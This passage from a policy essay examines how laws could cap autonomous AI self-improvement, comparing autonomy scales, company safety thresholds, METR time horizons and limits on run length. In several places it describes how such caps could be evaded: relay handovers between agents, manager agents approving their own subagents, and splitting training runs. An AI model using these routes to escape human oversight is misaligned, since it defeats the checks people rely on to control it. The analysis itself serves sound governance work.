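| AlphaEvolve improves its developer's systems | In | Chip design in, the rest depends on the gain | Out | For chips and training, not for scheduling |
| AutoResearch | In | Out, unless a finding carries over to larger models | Out | The subject, but not its importance |
| Customer fine-tunes a small model | In | Out | Out | That it is training, but not what for |

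A numerical library is a collection of routines for calculations such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Weather models and AI training programs both use these routines. If an agent makes multiplication 2% faster, a frontier developer and a weather service both get 2% more from their chips wherever multiplication takes up the time. The agent's instructions, its edits and the tests are the same for both. A sensible law would exempt this work, because restricting it would affect much of scientific computing to prevent a small gain in AI. But a frontier developer could then assign agents to hundreds of such routines and call all of it general maintenance.

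**Training data.** One employee of a frontier developer told a workshop organized by Toner and colleagues that he had used internal AI tools to make around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model practices and receives a score. Producing such tasks is part of building the next model, so it belongs in any definition of AI research. However, this work is very hard to recognize. A broken web shop with an export button to repair and a set of tests to pass could be used to train a model or to examine a job applicant, and only the destination of the files shows which. Article VIII is unclear here because it lists training methods and does not mention data. A new recipe for generating exercises might count as a method, but another thousand exercises from an old recipe probably would not.

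Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve, its system for searching for better algorithms, on data center scheduling, chip design and the training of AI models. Genewein and colleagues cite it as a concrete form of algorithmic self-improvement. The chip work clearly counts under Article VIII, which lists more efficient AI chips regardless of the size of the gain, and an inspector would recognize the subject from the task. Better training methods also count if they save enough computation. Scheduling resembles the numerical library, because a program that fits the same jobs onto fewer machines frees computing power for web search and email as well as the next training run, and a request to pack jobs more tightly doesn't show which will benefit. The five-step definition excludes all three uses because people write the scoring function.

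**AutoResearch.** In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published AutoResearch, a small program that lets an agent run machine learning experiments. *The AutoResearch Moment* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how it splits the work. A person writes the instructions in a file called program.md. The agent edits another file, train.py, which trains a small language model, and runs it for five minutes. If the model predicts unseen text better than before, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it undoes the change and tries something else.

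He and colleagues represent a research project as seven parts, A = ⟨O, P, S, E, B, V, C⟩: the objective, the program of instructions and permissions, the search, the policy on evidence, the budget, the verification procedure, and the rule for when a result is good enough to publish. In AutoResearch, the agent takes over most of the search, and people remain responsible for the other six parts. A regulator could therefore see AutoResearch as human-led research when counting the parts, or as automated research when counting the experiments.

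Improving train.py is AI research by any ordinary meaning, but the scale is tiny. A high-end AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a five-minute run on one chip uses about 3 × 10¹⁷, some 30,000 times fewer than the 10²² at which monitoring of training starts under the MIRI draft. The resulting model also does not replace the agent, so the agent is not improving itself. But a frontier developer could run the same setup and use the tricks that work in its next large model. The task would look the same if a student ran it at home, but the results would feed into a self-improvement loop only at the developer.

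Suppose an insurer asks a coding agent to fine-tune a small model to sort claims, which means training an existing model further on the insurer's own examples. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a fragment of a word). Training a billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of claims would then take about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, more than 100,000 times below MIRI's monitoring threshold. Article VIII also exempts the work as an application. But it falls under the definition of Toner and colleagues, because a model gets better at something. An inspector could see from the commands that the agent was training a model, but not whether it was training a claims sorter or testing a method for use on a much larger model, because researchers also try new methods on small models first.

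### Whether autonomy settles the doubtful cases

An autonomy cap settles these cases for supervised work. When a person approves every step listed in the law, the agent stays below the cap, and nobody has to decide whether the numerical library is AI research. This is an advantage over Article VIII, under which close supervision would not make prohibited chip design legal.

Above the cap, the definition of AI self-improvement is as vague as it would be without a cap. If the weather service lets an agent work on the library without approvals, its lawyers have to know whether the work counts. They can't determine that from the agent's instructions or its independence, because the definition depends on how the result is used. For example, knowing that no person approved the edits to a scheduling program doesn't show whether the freed chips will be used to train a model. The Huxiu column's five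 tiers have the same problem.

Lawmakers could avoid the problem by capping autonomy for all work, but then the weather service and the insurer would lose their unsupervised agents too. Capping only frontier developers would exempt the insurer and cover the developer's own schedulers and training data, but it would miss a contractor who writes the data and a small laboratory whose discovery everyone copies.

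A third possible rule would require a person's approval when outside work enters the training of a large general-purpose model. The library upgrade, the thousand exercises and the AutoResearch trick would all need approval when a developer adopted them, and the claims sorter would never need it. Inspectors could identify large training runs by counting operations and would no longer have to guess the purpose of each task. But agents could search for improvements for months without supervision until a result was ready to use. The rule could help people keep track of what goes into a model, but it would do little to slow the research that produces the improvements.

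## How autonomy levels are defined

A law that caps autonomy has to specify a level, and researchers have published several scales. Most have five or six levels, from a person doing nearly everything to a system acting alone. But the scales measure different things, such as the role left to the user, the share of the work the system does, or the authority an organization gives it, so the same coding agent can be at level 3 on one scale and level 4 on another.

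The word "autonomy" also has two meanings. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers test agents, treats it as a capacity to operate without outside guidance. By that definition, an agent that could repair the export button alone is autonomous even if an engineer approves each of its commands. In the other sense, autonomy depends on how people have set the agent up, so requiring approval lowers it. A cap on autonomy has to use the second meaning, because under the first it would be a limit on capability, like the one Sanders and Casar proposed.

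### Levels named after a role

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which includes scales of capability and autonomy. On the autonomy scale, level 0 is work without AI. The AI is a tool at level 1, a consultant that helps when asked at level 2, and an equal collaborator at level 3. At level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while a person gives guidance, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. According to the paper, greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, though people can still choose a lower one.

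Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built on this approach but named the levels after the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", so the developer decides how autonomous an agent is. In their example, a user asks an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, tools and request stay the same at all five levels, and only the division of work between user and agent changes.

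| Level | User's role | What happens in the example | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans, searches and reads. The agent suggests search terms and summarizes on request. | Full control |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan. The user edits it and keeps some of the tasks. | Can take over any task at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which literature to explore further. | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes |
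| 4 | Approver | The agent shows its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It asks for logins and confirms the report's format. | Can approve or refuse when the agent asks |
| 5 | Observer | The agent finds the data, analyzes it and writes the report. | Can read logs and press an off-switch |

The level names are easy to misread. "Consultant" means the AI at level 2 of the older scale and the user at level 3 of the newer one. "Approver" is the second-highest level, though the name suggests strict supervision. At that level, the agent asks the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. Feng and colleagues consider an agent that must consult its user before every action to have low autonomy.

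They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that processes figures unsupervised all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but low agency. A cap on autonomy for all work would forbid this harmless agent but permit a supervised one with access to a whole computing cluster.

### Autonomy certificates

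Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. This body could be a government agency such as the British AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at a given level, such as level 3, and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests and, if the results matched the argument, grant a certificate that other developers and agents could read.

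A certificate would cover one set of technical specifications in one environment. A developer that gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a different kind of workspace would have to renew the certificate, though minor changes could get a faster review. This suits a product that changes a few times a year. A frontier developer probably changes its internal agents much more often, so it would be constantly renewing certificates or working without valid ones.

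The proposed test, called an assisted evaluation, measures how much help an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate. The tester first gives the agent a set of tasks and no help. If the agent reaches the chosen rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a user approves or rejects what the agent proposes, as at level 4. In later rounds the user becomes more involved until the agent reaches the rate, and the help it had by then determines its level.

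This procedure measures the least help an agent needs, which depends heavily on capability. Two agents with identical approval settings could receive different levels because one has a better model. A capable agent that asks permission before every command would fail the first round, because nobody would answer, and pass the second, when the user began to approve. It would then be rated level 4, although it belongs near the bottom of the scale. Evaluators could correct the result only by checking the log of how often it asked.

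### Levels by the work a system does alone

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Their scale refers to a principal, the person or group that directs the system:

- A.0: the system can act only as the principal dictates.
- A.1: it automates a single task and does the rest under direct oversight.
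- A.2: it automates a range of tasks while the principal stays engaged and ready to take over.
- A.3: it does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions.
- A.4: it does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them.
- A.5: it does all tasks without oversight or control.

These levels combine how much of the work the system can do with how closely someone supervises it. In cars, supervision tends to fall as ability rises, because a driver stops watching the road once the car can handle it. But a coding agent that can do an entire repair may still have to ask before each command, which puts it at A.4 by ability and A.2 by supervision. It is also unclear whether merging a repair into the shared code counts as one of the "critical decisions", and the company would presumably decide.

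Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on goal complexity, generality and efficacy (their power to affect their surroundings) as well as autonomy, which they don't treat as a measure of danger by itself. Efficacy depends on the environment, which can be simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. A coding agent that merges changes into a live website fits none of these well, because its mistakes reach real customers without passing through a person, but it moves no physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the ratings as a first attempt that needs refinement. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system has limited abilities, robustly aligned goals and no way to affect anything outside a contained space.

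### Permission and capability

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at ExxonMobil, rates each system on two scales. The Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, measures how much freedom the organization gives the system. The Autonomous Capability Level, from C1 to C5, measures the system's technical ability.

| Step | The person's part | What the agent may do | Ability at the matching C level |
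|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Hands on": does the task and calls on the agent | Single, bounded tasks when called | Recognizes patterns and returns results |
| 2 | "Instructions on": decides and acts | Gives advice | Reasons well enough to help with decisions |
| 3 | "Eyes on": supervises | Multi-step work, if a person approves its actions, someone can reverse them, or there is another way to limit the damage | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that a person has defined |
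| 4 | "Mind on": sets goals and limits beforehand | Open-ended work without approval of individual actions, some of which may be irreversible | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | "Mind off": sets policy | Runs operations within that policy | Monitors itself, adapts and runs whole operations |

A system's capability limits how much autonomy it can be permitted, so a C3 system can receive at most A3. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable and choose a lower level if it isn't. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

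ExxonMobil has applied these levels to a system that finds and repairs gaps in its drilling data. The system is at C4 because it can turn the request "find and fix data gaps" into a search, a diagnosis and a repair. ExxonMobil runs it at A3 because an unsupervised job to reload missing data could corrupt other systems that depend on the data. A second system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act at A3, but ExxonMobil limits it to giving advice, at A2, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

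A legislator could use this distinction directly. Zheng and colleagues place the most advanced coding agents at C4, but a company could still run one at A3 or A2 to comply with a cap on autonomy.

The rest of the scheme suits a company better than a regulator. ExxonMobil decides for itself whether a risk is acceptable, using its own questionnaire. The reversibility test also works poorly for AI research. Zheng and colleagues give a coding agent's changes to a code repository as an example of reversible actions, unlike commands sent to a chemical plant. A developer can undo a change to its training code and delete the resulting model, but its staff will still know any better training method the agent discovered.

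### Rating autonomy from an agent's code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rate agents without running them, by reading the software around the model that determines what the agent can do and when it has to ask. They tested the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They rate an application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes. The actions available to the agent and the environment it runs in concern impact. The other three attributes concern oversight: how the agents interact, how people stay involved, and how well people can observe the system.

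AutoGen's setting for human involvement has three values, and an inspector can read it in minutes. With "always", the agent asks a person after every step. With "terminate", it involves a person only in deciding when to stop, and with "never" it doesn't ask at all.

Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen. Seven never consulted the user, one did so only about when to stop, and two always did. Eight let agents execute code, which allows almost any action. The raters agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, because developers can add their own tools that a reader of the code may miss.

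Even the "always" setting, which looks easiest to interpret, can mislead, because an agent using it will continue without a person after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply. Dream Team and an application based on GraphRAG posed another difficulty. In both, one agent consults a person, as a fallback or as the main source of input, while the other agents work without human involvement. The researchers rated them at opposite ends for human involvement. They also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after each mouse click, and think the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

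### The EU AI Act's wording

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses autonomy to help define what an AI system is. It covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, meaning that they have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" (quoted in Cihon et al.). The Act does not list the levels, and any coding agent has some degree of independence, whether an engineer reads each command or leaves the agent to run unattended. This looseness is sensible in a definition that has to cover many kinds of software, but it gives regulators no threshold for too much autonomy.

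A definition of full autonomy alone would not separate permitted coding agents from banned AI self-improvement either. NIST guidance from 2005, which Cihon and colleagues also cite, defines a system as fully autonomous if people can expect it to finish an assigned job of limited scope without their help. Claude could meet that definition in its two-hour repair of the crashing training jobs, because one repair is narrow in scope, but so could an agent that trains the next model unaided.

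### Company thresholds for AI research

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, policies that describe which model abilities would call for stronger safeguards. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include thresholds for AI research. These thresholds measure what models can do or how much they speed up progress, so they don't give legislators a ready-made limit on autonomy.

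The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has two tests, and meeting either one is enough. The first is whether Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

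Progress compounds, so doubling its rate more than doubles the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The company revised the second test twice in 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the test concerns the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July, it excluded cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

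Neither test depends on supervision. Anthropic could meet the second test if research went twice as fast, even with engineers approving every command. It would not meet that test if agents worked unsupervised but a shortage of computing power kept progress at its old pace, though it might then meet the first. One clause of the policy does refer to how people use a model. It requires the company's regular risk reports to cover any internal model that it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", but it does not forbid anything.

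According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic disclosed on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged, with acknowledged uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. Zinner writes that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the unredacted report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

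If it reaches its warning threshold for AI self-improvement, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, and strengthen its security. It does not plan to lower its agents' autonomy, so a company can cross such a threshold without changing who approves which actions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Evidence of that would be a superhuman research-scientist agent, or developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently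 reduced the risks, and for a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

These terms are hard for outsiders to test. The online essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that no criterion distinguishes a superhuman research scientist from current models, which are superhuman only in narrow ways. It adds that outside organizations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement.

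The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches one when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and the other when it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost.

Company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Legislators who draw on these frameworks will find plenty of language about dangerous capabilities and very little about permitted autonomy.

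### One agent in three configurations

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to repair the export button, with the same model and tools in three configurations. In the first, an engineer approves every command before the agent runs it. In the second, the agent works on its own copy of the code, and the engineer approves the final change before it joins the shared code. In the third, the agent works overnight and merges the change itself once the tests pass, and the engineer reads the log in the morning. The table applies each scale's definitions to these configurations.

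| Scale | Engineer approves every command | Engineer approves the final change | Agent runs overnight and merges by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3 or 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Feng and colleagues | 1 or 2 | 4 | 5 (4 if it can ask for help) |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | A3 | A3 | A4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | C4 | C4 | C4 |
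| Cihon and colleagues, human involvement | Lower | Middle | Higher |
| EU AI Act | Some autonomy | Some autonomy | Some autonomy |
| Company thresholds | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The scales differ most on the first two configurations. Moving from approval of every command to approval of the final change raises the agent by two or three levels on Feng and colleagues' scale. The agent's level stays the same on the permission scale, because A3 covers both actions that a person approves and actions that someone can reverse. Morris and colleagues' older scale might already place the agent at level 4 in the first configuration, because the agent leads the work while the engineer only reacts.

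The effect of a law that banned anything above "level 3" would therefore depend heavily on which scale it used. Under Feng and colleagues' levels, only the first configuration would be legal, and programmers could no longer let an agent finish a repair before they looked at it. Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, or the permission scale, the second configuration would also be legal. The overnight agent would be illegal under all of them.

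Banning only the top level would be easier to agree on but also easier to avoid. At level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, the user's only means of involvement is an off switch. If the developer let the overnight agent stop and ask for a missing password, it would be at level 4, even on nights when it never asked.

### Which boundary a legislator could use

The line between A3 and A4 on the permission scale comes closest to a usable limit. It depends on what a company authorizes, so a better model doesn't move it. Applying it also means answering a factual question, whether the agent may take important actions that no person has approved or is supervising.

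ExxonMobil's scheme would need two changes to work in a law. An outside authority would have to set the level instead of the company, and a list of actions would have to replace the test of reversibility. The list could include merging changes into training code, starting a training run above a given size, and giving an agent new permissions. Feng and colleagues describe something similar at level 4, where the user specifies before the work begins which actions need approval. In a law, the regulator would specify them. An inspector could then look for those approval steps in the agent's software, as Cihon and colleagues did, without working out a level.

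Under such a list, an engineer could let the agent repair the export button overnight, because nothing in that job is on the list, but the agent would need approval before changing the training code. Developers would have a reason to split one large training run into several below the size limit, so the list would need regular revision. Requiring approval can also add little protection. Feng and colleagues write that if a user can let a level 4 agent do something with one simple approval, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent.

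### When the user is an AI

On several scales, the supervisor does not have to be a person. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that direction usually comes from people but may come from another AI system. In an assisted evaluation, an AI could stand in for the user.

This leaves a large gap in any cap that borrows their definitions. If a manager agent assigns work to 20 other agents and approves each of their commands, Feng and colleagues' definition puts those 20 agents at level 1 or 2, the same as an agent whose every command an engineer reads. Yet no person has approved anything since the manager started. A regulator who certified agents one at a time would find 20 closely supervised agents and one that was not. If the manager asked an engineer for a single approval at the end, it would be at level 4, and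 no agent in the group would be at level 5.

Cihon and colleagues noticed the same difficulty in AutoGen, where one agent can talk to a person while it runs many others without direct human input, so a check for a human in the loop would find one. The ExxonMobil framework is harder to evade in this way because its permission levels refer to humans and its reviewers judge a group of agents as a single system. For example, each agent in the drilling-data system is at C3, but together they reach C4.

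A statute could do the same by requiring approval from a natural person and by treating the manager and its 20 agents as one system. Adding more layers of agents would then not lower the system's level. But the engineer would be responsible for the listed actions of all 21 agents, and would have far less time to examine each one.

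## Run length as a measure of autonomy

A legislator who finds autonomy levels too disputable could instead ban "long-running" agents. Hours are easy to understand, and many people picture unattended overnight work when they worry about AI research without humans. But "long-running" can refer to four different quantities, and the same night's work can be short by one and very long by another.

### Four quantities behind "long-running"

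Run length is how long an agent works, in clock time, before it stops or a person intervenes. Suppose an engineer starts a manager agent at 6 p.m. and goes home, and the manager keeps 20 coding agents busy with half-hour jobs until 8 a.m. The run length is 30 minutes for each job and 14 hours for the manager. The time between human interventions is 14 hours for the whole group, however often its members start and stop. The coding agents do 280 agent-hours of work in total (20 × 14), though one could also count their work in tokens or in actions, such as edits and commands.

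A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is a property of the model and does not depend on how long an engineer leaves agents running. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against interpreting it as how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

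A ban on models with a time horizon above four hours would therefore limit capability, as the Sanders and Casar bill would. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, has a time horizon of nearly five hours, so under this ban a programmer could not use it even for a 30-second edit. A ban on runs longer than four hours would leave almost everything people do with that model legal.

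### How METR estimates time horizons

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled programmers and engineers to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve on which the probability of success *p* falls as the human time *t* rises:

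ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log *t*

The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The left side is then zero, so log *t* = *a*/*b*. For the 80% horizon, the left side is ln 4 (about 1.39), so *t* is shorter.

A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance at two-hour tasks on average, but its chance at any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

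Estimates have become less precise as models have improved. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take that figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

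The trend is steadier than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 12 hours into about 5 or 28. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

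METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came out on November 20. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success requires judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot, compared with the seven months METR estimated in 2025. If the four-month pace holds, models would reach a legal limit set at twice the current best model's horizon in four months.

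Horizons measured in tests may also be a poor guide to ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. The extrapolation gave the best models on September 1 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, so OpenAI's figure must have been about 12 minutes. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses, and the extrapolation is not a METR measurement. Even so, the gap is too wide for a law to depend on a single number.

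### How long coding agents run in practice

The most detailed public data on run length come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reports how long turns last in interactive Claude Code sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling slightly.

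Run length rose smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that people were gradually giving the models more of the autonomy they could already handle. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving steps to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not measure whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced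 users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool by an agent, from customers who run Claude through their own software. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

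These data are least informative about the agents a time limit would target. The turn lengths come only from interactive sessions, in which a person is usually at the keyboard. Anthropic could not measure run length for customers' own agents because it had no reliable way to link separate requests into one run. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. That average does not show that runs were long, because many short turns can add up to 20 hours.

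Studies define a turn differently, too. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which also uses Claude Code data, counts a turn as over only when a person provides input. If a script restarted an agent every ten minutes all night, Anthropic's definition would give dozens of short turns and Jellyfish's would give one long turn.

Individual runs can be far longer than Anthropic's 45 minutes. At a December 2025 talk, an OpenAI engineer described a run of about 12 hours by Codex, the company's coding agent. An earlier run took seven hours and more than 200 rounds of testing to produce a change of roughly 500 lines.

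OpenAI has since reported in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that its researchers use agents throughout the day, often several at once. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, agents worked a total of 24.8 hours for every eight-hour human workday, counting the agents that other agents launched. That total equals about three agents working without a break throughout that workday, but it does not show how long any of them ran.

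People still intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully (Gear Live, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Results varied widely by type of work, and the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

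### A four-hour limit

If a law forbade any agent to run for more than four hours without a person checking in, almost no interactive use of Claude Code in early 2026 would have come near the limit. Both of the long Codex runs would have exceeded it, though the seven-hour run ended in a patch that an engineer could read in an afternoon.

Under the limit, a developer could start 200 agents at nine in the morning and let them all work until one. If the work could be split 200 ways, the agents would do 800 agent-hours of research between check-ins, as much as the agents in Anthropic's April experiment on AI safety did in total.

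Much work cannot be split like that. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them at the same time. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A time cap would seem to restrict this kind of work most, since 200 agents cannot start the tenth fix until the first nine are done.

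However, agents can get around a limit on run length by working in a relay. Suppose the limit is four hours and a project needs 40 hours of continuous work by one agent. Shortly before its time is up, the agent writes down what it has tried, what failed and what should come next, and stops. A script starts a new agent, which reads the notes and continues. The project becomes ten runs of four hours, and if the law limits only run length, all ten are legal even if no person looks at any of them. In the 12-hour Codex run, the agent already kept an updated plan file of this sort, and The Rundown AI describes experimental Codex support for keeping notes when an agent's working memory fills up. Some knowledge would be lost at each handover, so ten runs might achieve less than one long run.

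Limiting the time between human interventions closes this gap, because starting a new agent does not restart the clock. An engineer who checks in at 9 a.m., 1 p.m. and 5 p.m. can start three runs a day. If the project begins on Monday at 9 a.m., it ends on Thursday at 1 p.m. instead of Wednesday at 1 a.m., a delay of a day and a half. But the law would have to define what counts as checking in. If pressing a key is enough, one person could restart the clock for all 200 agents at once. If each agent needs its own check, that person has 72 seconds for each (see "When human approval is meaningful").

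The number of agents also matters more than run length to the fear behind the rule. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a scenario, studied by Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research, in which a company runs thousands or millions of copies of an AI as good as a top researcher. The company would still have that workforce if each copy stopped after four hours and handed its notes to the next.

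### Faster models under a fixed clock

A four-hour limit on run length can allow more work when the model writes faster. In early 2026 Anthropic released a setting that makes Claude Opus 4.6 produce text 2.5 times faster, so an agent could write in four hours what would otherwise take ten. Where writing speed had limited the agent, the limit would become 2.5 times looser without any change to the model or the law.

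Better models loosen the four-hour limit further because they need fewer attempts. Claude repaired the crashing training jobs in two hours, work that would normally have taken two or three days. At that rate, four hours would cover most of a person's working week. One striking repair doesn't establish a typical rate, but even an agent three times as fast as a person would do 12 hours of human work within the limit, and 200 such agents would do 2,400 hours, more than a person works in a year.

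In other cases, run length is mostly waiting time. An agent that starts a 30-hour test and reads the result at the end has worked for a few minutes but run for more than a day. In AutoResearch, Karpathy's program for small experiments, every training run takes five minutes, so one agent can do at most 48 experiments in the four hours between check-ins. A faster chip could let each experiment train a larger model or use more data, but it would not allow more experiments. With enough chips, 200 agents could do up to 9,600 experiments in the same time.

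A regulator could shorten the limit as models improve, much as Article VIII's drafters expect to revise their categories. But that single limit would have to account for speed, ability and the number of agents.

### Hours, tokens, actions and unreviewed changes

Other units avoid some of these problems and create new ones.

| Cap on | Ordinary programming it would hinder | AI research it would miss |
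|---|---|---|
| Hours per run | Slow tests and large upgrades | Many short runs, in parallel or in a relay |
| Tokens | Reading a huge body of code to find one bug | A short command that starts a large training run |
| Actions | Repeated rounds of testing and correction | One script that launches hundreds of experiments |
| Unreviewed changes | Automatic merging of routine updates | Experiments that produce a finding but no merged code |

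A **token limit** holds up best as models get faster, because an agent that writes 2.5 times faster uses its allowance 2.5 times sooner. Developers already count tokens for billing, and the counts could help separate ordinary users from frontier laboratories, where agent use is very heavy. Gear Live puts the 90th percentile of daily spending at OpenAI at over $7,000, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers there spend up to $23,000 a day. But a token limit covers only what the agent reads and writes, not the computation the agent starts, which in AI research is often much larger. The limit would also need regular tightening as models do more with fewer tokens.

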